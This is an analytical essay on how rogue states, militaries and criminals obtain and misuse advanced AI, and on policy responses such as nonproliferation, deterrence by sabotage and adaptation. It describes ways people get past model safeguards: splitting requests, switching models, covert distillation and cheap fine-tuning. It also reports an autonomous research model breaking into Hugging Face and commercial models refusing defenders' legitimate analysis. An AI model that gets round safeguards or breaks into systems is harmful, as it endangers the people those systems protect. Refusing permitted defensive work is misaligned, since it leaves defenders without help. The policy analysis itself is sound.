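# Advanced AI in the hands of rogue states, unrestrained militaries and criminals

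## Who the actors are and how they obtain AI

Safeguards on artificial intelligence constrain only people who use it through a provider that applies them. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, train those models to refuse dangerous requests, filter users' inputs and the models' outputs, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and close the accounts of people they catch. Someone who obtains a capable model elsewhere, or who uses a provider under another person's identity, escapes some or all of these safeguards.

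In February 2018, twenty-six researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report on the misuse of AI by what the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, called "rogue states, criminals, and terrorists". They reasoned that a trained system often does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and that more copies of it can do more of the task. Powerful computers and drones cost money, but software and research findings spread easily, and other groups were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks. They concluded that more actors can carry out a given attack, that those who already could can attack more often, and that victims once not worth the effort become worth attacking.

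Their running example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster studies one victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, but if AI does the research and writing, the fraudster does not even need to speak the victim's language.

Since then, real cases have replaced invented scenarios as evidence. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, counting only bans with enough detail to study. Anyone can now rent advanced AI. Kyle Chan writes in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in a security dialogue, that access to models that program better than nearly everyone costs several hundred dollars.

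### Four kinds of actor

The actors who cause most of the concern differ chiefly in what they lack.

Sanctioned or isolated states, such as Iran and North Korea, have engineers, budgets and intelligence services, but they lack lawful access to AI from the leading American companies, which do not sell to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's own report on operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude help compile targeting handbooks on US naval forces from public data. The same account was also used to build software for Iranian state systems.

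The armed forces of major powers have money, staff, computers and domestic companies to supply them, and no one can forbid them to build military AI. The laws of war govern how they fight, but no binding treaty written for military AI limits what they build. This is true of the United States as well as China and Russia. Anthropic banned a China-based researcher who was writing software to plan the suppression of air defences, and whom it linked to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Anthropic's six weapons cases come from China (three), Russia (two) and Yemen (one), but the company found them by looking for breaches of its own terms, which exclude users in certain countries, so they are not a full count of the militaries that use AI.

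Some armed groups govern territory, so they can tax, run workshops, keep staff for years and test what they build, but they lack a recognised government's access to suppliers. In the case in Anthropic's files, a cell in northern Yemen, where the Houthi movement rules, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles.

Criminals and lone individuals have the least money and the fewest skilled colleagues, so they gain the most from a tool that stands in for such colleagues. Anthropic reports that an activist hacker with stolen credentials, several unconnected profiteers and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims at once, which a year earlier would have taken a team of specialists. The company concludes that investigators can no longer reliably judge who is behind an attack by its sophistication.

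These categories overlap. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays, points out that models, data, talent and cloud services constantly cross the line between state and non-state use. A small team in Russia used Claude to build software for an attack-drone swarm. Anthropic judged the team to be freelancers rather than a state body. The team said it had funding from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this. A rule aimed only at states or only at criminals might miss such a team.

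### The label "rogue state"

American officials supplied most of this vocabulary. Ronald Reagan spoke of "outlaw states" in July 1985. Anthony Lake, Bill Clinton's national security adviser, gave the idea its standard form in a 1994 article in *Foreign Affairs*, which named North Korea, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Iraq. Officials usually accused such states of supporting terrorism, committing aggression against neighbours and pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Madeleine Albright, as secretary of state, replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in June 2000, but the older term soon returned. George W. Bush put Iraq, Iran and North Korea in an "axis of evil" in January 2002, Condoleezza Rice spoke of "outposts of tyranny" in 2005, and Mike Pompeo called China a "rogue actor" in 2020.

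The usual objection to the term "rogue state" is that it reflects the speaker's alliances more than the state's conduct. Noam Chomsky and Jacques Derrida both attacked it on roughly these grounds, and William Blum applied it to the United States in a 2000 book. Turkish leaders' use of the term illustrates the objection more clearly. President Süleyman Demirel called Greece, a fellow NATO member, a rogue state in 1999 because of its alleged support for Kurdish militants. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has since used the term for Syria, Armenia, Israel and Cyprus.

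The objection shows that "rogue state" is a poor term for sorting governments, but it doesn't rule out that some governments defy the rules on weapons or the use of force. Some changes of status did follow changes of conduct. The United States removed Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006, after Libya had given up its unconventional weapons programmes. Cuba's removal in 2015 and later return to the list are harder to explain by changes in its conduct.

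The American list of state sponsors of terrorism is a legal designation. A country on it loses American aid and arms sales and faces tighter controls on what it can import. Calling a country a "sanctioned state" still reflects a political choice, but a reader can look up who made that choice and when, which isn't possible with "rogue state".

### Uplift and dual use

Whether any of these actors should worry us depends on how much more they can do with AI than with the other means available to them, which researchers call uplift. Satellite navigation gives a newcomer to a city a lot of uplift and a taxi driver of twenty years almost none. Anthropic tries to measure uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and each measurement depends on what the actor could already do. When a trained researcher used two of its weaker models to plan experiments on bird flu, the company judged that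 the help was mainly clerical. A mediocre model can therefore give a beginner more uplift than a capable model gives an expert.

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Brundage and colleagues note that a drone that delivers parcels on its own need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. Software that searches programs for security holes is also dual-use, because defenders use it to find holes to patch and attackers use it to find ways in.

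Because AI is dual-use, safeguards cannot simply block "bad" requests. A manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to draft price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all ordinary office work. Anthropic interpreted these tasks together as a scheme to get European-made goods to Russian government and defence customers through third countries.

### Four routes to a capable model

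The simplest way for these actors to get access to AI is to lie about who they are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through a website or an API. An API lets one program send requests to another and uses a secret key to identify the paying customer. The provider can inspect each request as it arrives and, unless it has agreed to keep no records, study the account's history afterwards.

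Excluded users get around bans by renting servers in a permitted country, opening accounts in invented names, using stolen keys, or going through resellers who pool many customers behind one account. Anthropic describes a case in which extortionists stole an AI key from a company they had broken into and used it against other organisations for about three weeks. Other users disguise their requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards did worse when he split the same project into small, innocent-looking web-development tasks.

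A third trick is to switch between models to avoid refusals. One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not operate, and its developers used a competitor's more permissive model for any prompt that Claude would refuse. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes shared American and Chinese guidelines to prevent it.

The provider is best placed to close this route, with some help from the cloud and payment companies that resellers depend on. Keeping it closed is harder than closing it once. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. These are also only the cases that Anthropic caught. Nobody outside the company can say how many it missed, and the company may not know either.

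An actor who uses an open-weight model has no account that the developer can ban. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that contain what it has learned. Some developers publish them, and anyone can then download the file, run the model on their own or rented machines, and retrain it until it stops refusing requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks, depending on the capability, and links powerful ones to many incidents of misuse. An actor who takes this route can therefore work privately, but with a model some months behind the best. Some actors combine this route with the first. The Chinese air-defence researcher used Claude but also ran another model on an internal network, and connected his software to that model.

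The developer, or a government with authority over it, can prevent this before release. After release, a website can take down the file, but this does not delete the copies people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models "come with no undo button". It also concedes that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far, because several years of public release without catastrophe are some evidence that the models of those years are safe, though only weak evidence about stronger models.

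Copying a closed model is harder, and there are two ways to do it. The first is to break into the developer's systems and steal the weights. The thief then has the whole model and can remove its refusals, just as he could with a published one. The only protection against this is the developer's own security, perhaps with help from its government's counter-intelligence service.

The other way, distillation, needs no break-in. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Whoever trains the student doesn't need to see inside the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over covertly distilling somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues sketched this possibility in 2018, describing attackers who reconstruct a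 remote system by sending it inputs and recording its answers.

Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China of distilling Claude. The largest campaign, which it attributes to the technology company Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, the operators made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then used the transcripts to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic is a commercial rival of the laboratories it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs on which it bases its account.

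If the account is even roughly right, though, it matters beyond the rivalry. The student model does not inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic's own experiments suggest that it can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges hardly touch on those subjects. Alibaba has also published the weights of many Qwen models, so a criminal who could never run 3,500 fake accounts may only have to wait until the student's weights are published and then download them. The teacher model's provider can slow this by detecting the accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, but it cannot control what the student's owner does with the student.

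Last, an actor can train a model on its own chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous clusters of specialised processors. Chan notes that the most powerful clusters are in the United States and China, whose laboratories also produce the vast majority of the top models. The American and Chinese governments can therefore obtain AI this way whatever any foreign company decides. Nearly all other actors cannot train frontier models for now, and governments that license exports of advanced chips, along with firms that make or rent out the chips, can keep it that way.

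Controls on bulk sales of advanced chips would hardly affect small training jobs for narrow models. The Russian freelancers, for example, rented a graphics-processing host to train a system to tell "enemy" from "friendly" targets in scraped Ukrainian combat footage.

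## The case for denying access

Every way of getting a capable model depends on something scarce or guarded: a provider's accounts, a developer's decision to publish, a file of weights, or a supply of advanced chips. Supporters of nonproliferation, the policy of stopping or slowing the spread of a dangerous capability, want companies and governments to guard these points closely. They accept that most of the people they would shut out are harmless, but they worry that a handful of dangerous people might be enough to cause serious harm.

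### Why the threat of punishment fails

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no known way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

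To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his scenario, a government could close its physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but scientists abroad would rediscover the method and some people would hide their materials. Although almost nobody wants to destroy a city, Bostrom expects that many would be lost.

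Bostrom's hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

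Ordinary deterrence threatens criminals with a punishment that outweighs what they would gain from the crime. It doesn't have to work on everyone, because a society can survive the murders that the threat of prison fails to prevent, but it could not survive the destruction of many cities. Some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would cause such destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that they make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 in a world of eight billion. He argues that deterrence would be inadequate against them even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator.

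A technology doesn't have to be very easy to use for this problem to arise. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to denying access. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states and no non-state actor believed to have had a bomb, and he partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation efforts. Secrecy did much less to hold back a rival superpower. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, and would have needed only another year or two without its spies.

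Still, Bostrom supports nonproliferation less than he first appears to. He calls censorship a stopgap at best and thinks restricting materials fails when the ingredients are everywhere. The general remedies he considers are far more drastic: policing that could intercept almost anyone preparing an attack, and global governance that could bind every state. The case for denying access to AI needs a further premise, that frontier AI resembles the real nuclear bomb more than the easily made one he imagines. This is true of training a frontier model, because of the chips it takes, but much less true of running a model with published weights.

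In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is heading towards "easy nukes" and warned against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt seems fair, within limits. The possibility of a technology that would destroy civilization by default is a reason to look for one, but we need evidence about particular weapons to tell whether AI is bringing one closer.

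### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that 1,000 independent actors each have a 0.1% chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. The chance that none of them attacks in a given year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one attack is about 63%. If denying access cuts the number of actors to 100, that chance falls to about 9.5%.

The chance that at least one actor attacks in a given year is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where n is the number of actors and p is each one's yearly chance of attacking. As n grows, this chance approaches 1, as Bostrom notes for any act that many people can each take alone. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured p for an attack of this kind.

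| Actors | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

The risk grows with time as well as with the number of actors. If nothing else changes, 100 actors over ten years pose the same 63% risk as 1,000 actors over one year. Cutting the number of actors by nine tenths therefore delays the danger considerably but does not remove it.

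The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the actors succeed or fail independently. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a certain method of attack works at all, and that if it does, each of the 1,000 actors has a 1% chance per year of succeeding with it. Each actor's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one attack is now about 10% instead of 63%, because the actors tend to fail together. A defence that works against all of them has a similar effect. Imitation may lead to more attacks after the first one, since a success can give other people the idea, but it would not make the first one more likely.

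Whether the actors are equally able affects the total risk less than one might expect. If ten of the 1,000 actors each have a 10% chance and the other 990 have none, the average is still 0.1% and the chance of an attack is about 65%. But the best policy would change to finding those ten and denying them access, since the other 990 pose no risk.

An actor is dangerous only with both intent and skill, and few people may have both. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 want to cause a catastrophe, but only one of them knows how, and that person has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given year. If an AI model gives nine more of the 50 the same skill, the yearly risk of a catastrophe rises from 10% to 65%. If the model instead mainly helps trained scientists who have no wish to attack anyone, the risk stays the same. The case for denial therefore depends on how much uplift AI gives to people who already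 want to do harm.

Halving the number of actors from 1,000 to 500 cuts the risk from 63% to 39% if the probabilities are known, but the benefit may be much smaller if they are not. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only about 5% or 10% of the risk from technologies of the "easy nukes" kind, because nobody knows, even to within several factors of ten, how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Halving their number prevents this only if the threshold lies between the old number and the new one.

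Bostrom uses this to argue against relying on changes in people's motives, but the same reasoning applies to access. Keeping a dangerous model from half of the people who would misuse it might achieve little. Denial has to shrink the group by a factor of ten or a hundred, which is a demanding standard for any real system of controls.

### Guarding chips, weights and safeguards

The most prominent plan for denying access is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They fear that the spread of AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists would make it easier for "rogue actors" to cause a catastrophe. Their strategy combines nonproliferation, deterrence between the great powers, and efforts to make one's own country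 more competitive.

Under the plan, governments would control advanced AI chips somewhat as they control fissile material. Exporters would need licences, and officials would track where the chips went and check that they stayed there. Features built into the chips could confirm their location or disable them if unauthorised users obtained them. These controls are aimed at actors who want to train a model or run a large one at scale.

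Chip controls do little once a finished model is stolen. Under the plan, developers would therefore protect model weights from outside hackers and their own employees, and would not release the weights of models that would give the public the means of mass destruction. Customers would still have access to such models through hosted services, so refusals and filters would have to block dangerous requests, and providers would check who their customers were before helping them with sensitive biology.

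These measures support one another, since safeguards don't stop a thief who has the weights, and a customer who can fool the provider has no need to steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation only delays access, which is easier to defend than a claim that it can deny access permanently. Bostrom makes a similar point about inventions that at first require specialised equipment. If only a small group can use them for a few years, society may have the chance to prepare other protection.

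Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the technical readiness of measures for denying access in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours building the capacity to halt dangerous AI development. They rated tracking chip shipments, limiting the release of open models and giving selected users controlled access as "high", meaning that no technical hurdle stands in the way. They rated protecting model weights and the research secrets used in training as "medium", and chips that report their own location and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes as "low".

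These grades are the authors' preliminary estimates, and they measure technology rather than political will. A government could ban the release of certain open models tomorrow, but developers in another country might release them anyway. Still, the grades suggest that governments could sensibly start with shipment records and customer checks, which need no inventions, while engineers work on tamper-resistant chips.

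### Who keeps the capability

Denying most people access to the most capable AI gives the few companies and governments that still hold it power over everyone who has to ask them for access. A company might use safety as a reason to exclude competitors, and a government might use monitoring intended to catch terrorists to catch dissidents as well.

Bostrom takes this danger seriously, although he says little about how to weigh it. Better tools of social control could protect a despotic regime from rebellion or help an intolerant majority impose its views. A world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. Even a surveillance system kept on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

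The many-actors calculation shows how serious the objection is. If 100 actors each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk is about 9.5%. If denial leaves only ten holders, but each now has a 1% chance per year of misusing its unchecked position, the yearly risk is about 9.6%, so the policy has not reduced it. Nobody knows the right figure for the holders, but anyone who argues for denial by setting it to zero is simply assuming that the objection is wrong.

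Supporters of denying access can reply that their restrictions are narrow. Keeping a virology model away from anonymous customers gives its owner far less power than a monopoly over all advanced AI would. This is a good reply where developers can separate the dangerous ability from the rest. In dual-use fields such as cybersecurity they often cannot, so whoever imposes a supposedly narrow restriction also decides which firms may defend themselves with the best tools.

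Bostrom suggests dividing control of a surveillance system, so that it works only with the permission of several independent parties and officials see only the information they need. The same idea could apply to access to AI. The design is attractive, but Bostrom leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to spread the benefits of AI, including some control over computing power, more widely among citizens. That might limit the power of the few in the long run, but it does not protect an excluded researcher while the controls are new.

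The defenders' better answer is about timing. After a catastrophe, a frightened public would probably accept far harsher measures than anyone proposes now. Bostrom argues that a careful system begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a crisis. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development", but argue that targeted oversight now could reduce later intrusion. This is a reasonable argument for early and limited controls, but a poor one for controls without an expiry date or an outside check, since governments seldom give up powers they find convenient.

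### Deterrence by sabotage

None of this would stop the United States or China, which have their own chips and laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence for these two countries, and call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear strategy's "mutual assured destruction". Deterrence can work on a government with cities and data centres to lose, even if it fails against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

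Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The state might dominate its rivals if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone might suffer if it loses control, so its rivals have a reason to stop the project either way. They also have the means, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Knowing this, the state should hold back from trying to dominate. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

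Sabotage might escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which examines several ways states might manage the technology, also lists poisoning models and attacking the chip supply chain. It agrees that a standoff of this kind may be the default.

One objection is that threats of sabotage could start the war they are supposed to prevent. A government that loses a data centre to a foreign attack may retaliate, and its rival may then strike back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of the idea that one country should hurry to build human-level AI first, adds that MAIM works only if the leaders on both sides already believe in it, and that there may always be "someone who doesn't get the word". A leader who has never accepted that a training run justifies sabotage will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

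Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Bostrom recounts the common view that the Cold War became more stable once each side had weapons, especially on submarines, that would survive a first strike and let it retaliate. MAIM instead requires each side's AI projects to remain vulnerable. A country that expects its rival to hide or harden its data centres therefore has a reason to attack before it does.

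Mild sabotage may also be too weak to deter anyone. One reader of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post in which Hendrycks presented the strategy, objected that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there are dozens of major data-centre campuses run by several companies. If the reader is right, a state determined to stop a project would soon have to turn to physical attacks, the most dangerous part of the plan.

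Hendrycks and colleagues answer that they are describing existing incentives and do not advocate attacks. This reply is only partly convincing. Rivals might consider sabotage even if no one had named it. But advising governments to build a strategy around the threat goes beyond describing incentives, and governments that take the advice will prepare the means to carry out the threat.

A more persuasive reply is that states can make the standoff safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that the standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing and has enough capacity for sabotage, and that governments can increase both. It cites the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly over one another's territory to check on military activity. Clear warnings about which projects would provoke a response would also help. By then, though, the two sides would be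 cooperating a good deal, and they could perhaps agree on limits directly instead.

Defenders can also say that an unrestrained race would be worse, and *Against racing to AGI* grants that such a race would raise the risk of escalation too. That is a strong reply to anyone who prefers the race, but a weaker one to someone who prefers a treaty. The paper also warns that the standoff could affect what kind of AI gets built, because a state that needs systems able to prevail over a powerful adversary has a reason to build ones that seek power.

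## The case for preparing society and keeping AI open

Advocates of denying access concede that their measures only delay the spread of dangerous AI. Some of their critics accept the delay and want to use it to build defences. Others doubt that restrictions are worthwhile and consider wide access to AI one of the defences. Both camps rely on adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the harm a society can expect once a given capability has spread to a given extent.

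### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts most of the argument for denying access. She grants that some terrorists would use advanced AI to attempt attacks, and that one success could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that strict, lasting nonproliferation is the way to manage this risk.

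Her reason is that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier can therefore concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, while one aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more and more machines over time. Toner thinks a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years.

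She compares this with a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring large uranium stocks and enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would instead treat the time lag between frontier models and widely available equivalents as an "adaptation buffer", in which governments know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying openly available equivalents or by forecasting the capability earlier. She argued in 2025 that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, since OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such help.

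Many of the preparations she lists need no AI. Governments could teach critical infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Software companies could build the newest models' capabilities into common defensive tools before attackers get the same capabilities.

Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to prevent proliferation indefinitely, but they accept that their controls only buy time. The disagreement is therefore narrower than she suggests, and is mostly about where governments should put their money and effort. She also says that many people who call for nonproliferation want, when pressed, a delay of a year or two. She is already close to Hendrycks and colleagues on export controls, which she thinks can realistically limit who builds the largest clusters.

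### Defences outside the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of restriction. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI is likely to follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, which societies absorbed gradually. They doubt that safeguards inside a model can be the main protection against misuse, because a model often lacks the context that makes a request harmful. A fraudster and a marketing department may both ask for a persuasive email. The harm comes from combining the email with a list of targets and stolen passwords, which never reach the model.

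They would therefore put the main defences at the point of attack. They would rely on mail filters, browsers that block malicious websites, secure operating systems and trained staff against phishing, and on controlling and screening what people can buy against biological weapons.

The phishing example is well chosen, but it doesn't apply to every kind of misuse. Someone who asks how to make a particular virus more transmissible has put most of the relevant context into the question. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. That follows only if patient tutoring from an AI helps an attacker no more than reading the same information online, which is what studies of uplift try to find out.

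Opponents of restriction have a stronger argument when they say that it creates weaknesses of its own. If a few companies supply everybody, one flaw in a model exposes every application built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. A country that has relied on restricting access will also be badly prepared when somebody steals or leaks a model's weights.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) cites a precedent in programs that find security holes automatically. Such programs have long worked at a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They became core defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. The paper doesn't claim that such transitions go smoothly. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading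 shopping sites and search engines.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restrictions threaten liberty. A ban on releasing a model burdens a company that has harmed no one in order to prevent future harms, and governments may impose it by executive order instead of legislation. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. This precedent suits their argument, though, because the government mainly feared that criminals would hide their messages, and mistakenly releasing a very dangerous AI model could do much more harm.

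By 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor said that restricting access might help in the short run, which brings them closer to Toner. They still disagree with her about openness. She values the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years, while their 2025 essay listed open releases among the policies that make society more resilient. They recommended pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, though a change would affect only later releases.

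### Whether limits on open models backfire

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, goes further in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), arguing that limits on open models may undermine safety. He expects people who lose access to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers in places with less oversight, which would make their activity harder to audit. As evidence, he cites a smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips before American authorities broke it up in 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

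This shows that people evade restrictions, but Gomes needs to show that restrictions backfire. An employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot is not a terrorist, and prosecutors presumably slowed the smugglers they caught. Gomes would have to show that the people displaced by restrictions do more harm than they would have done with open access, and he doesn't compare the two.

Gomes's conclusion is milder than his title. He grants that limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, and objects mainly to relying on limits alone. He would rather build oversight into AI chips, which would keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to a licensing body. But he also describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own retraining service to compromise the safeguards of one of its closed models, with as few as ten examples and for less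 than $0.20. A training run that small would fall far below any sensible threshold for recording.

### Who waits when a developer withholds a model

Whether restriction helps or harms depends partly on who would have got the capability anyway. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, analyses this question mathematically. A developer that already has a dual-use AI model can keep it behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none. Commey asks which choice is best for society as a whole.

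A developer's decision to release or withhold a model affects three groups. If the developer withholds it, sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised gang, can steal, copy or buy something comparable, but most opportunistic attackers cannot. Defenders, the many scattered people who maintain software and protect organisations, must also look for a substitute if the developer denies them access.

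Each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate, λ per year. Its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Publishing the model immediately raises this chance to 1. If having the capability is worth q to a group, publication adds an expected q × e^(−λt) to what the group can do at time t. When the model is equally useful to every group, publication adds most to those that would otherwise have waited longest.

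Suppose sophisticated adversaries wait six months on average, defenders wait two years, opportunists never find a substitute, and q is 1 for all three groups. The position after one year is as follows.

| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds the model | Chance of a substitute after one year | Expected capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 6 months | 86% | 0.14 |
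| Defenders | 2 years | 39% | 0.61 |
| Opportunistic attackers | No substitute | 0% | 1.00 |

Withholding the model in this example barely hinders the most capable attackers but greatly hinders defenders. Whether the developer should publish it also depends on how much harm opportunists would do with it. Suppose one unit of capability prevents one unit of harm when defenders have it and causes one unit when sophisticated adversaries have it. Publication then prevents 0.47 more units of harm than it causes, before counting opportunists. If opportunists would cause more than 0.47 units in total, withholding is better. Withholding could be better even if they would cause less, because a published model stays available permanently and may cause harm later.

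The comparison can also reverse if the model is more useful to one side. If it were five times as useful to the adversaries as to the defenders, publication would add 0.68 to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders.

The central result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey also compares all four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards comes out best in 43.6% of them, early release to defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. Controlled access rises to 38.2% in the quarter of cases with the most opportunistic misuse. These figures are not probabilities. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, and with wider ranges controlled access nearly matches publishing with safeguards (32.3% against 33.4%).

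Commey considers the most consequential assumption to be that wider benefits, such as privacy and competition, increase the more openly the developer releases the model. The calculation also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. But the substitute may be another company's open-weight model, which adversaries and defenders can download on the same day. Withholding then delays both by about the same amount, so it gives adversaries less of an advantage than the calculation suggests. Opportunists can download the rival's model too, so withholding holds them back only until it is published.

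Defenders who rely on commercial AI models can be refused help when they need it. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the company's staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models refused because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events with an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines. Commey notes that OpenAI traced the intrusion to one of its own research models under test, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary hackers. It also supports less than full openness, since a provider could give vetted defenders a private copy or emergency permission without publishing anything.

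### What can be ready in a few months

The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models now trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). That delay helps defenders only if they put protections in place before attackers get the capability.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that the defence is ready first. If defenders deploy at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and public release comes after τ years, the chance is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). The figures below assume that release comes after six months and that adversaries would otherwise take a year on average to find a substitute.

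| Average time to put the defence in place | Chance that it is ready first |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% |
| 6 months | 52% |
| 1 year | 32% |
| 5 years | 8% |

Even the last figure is generous, because the formula allows a five-year project to finish by luck in its first few months.

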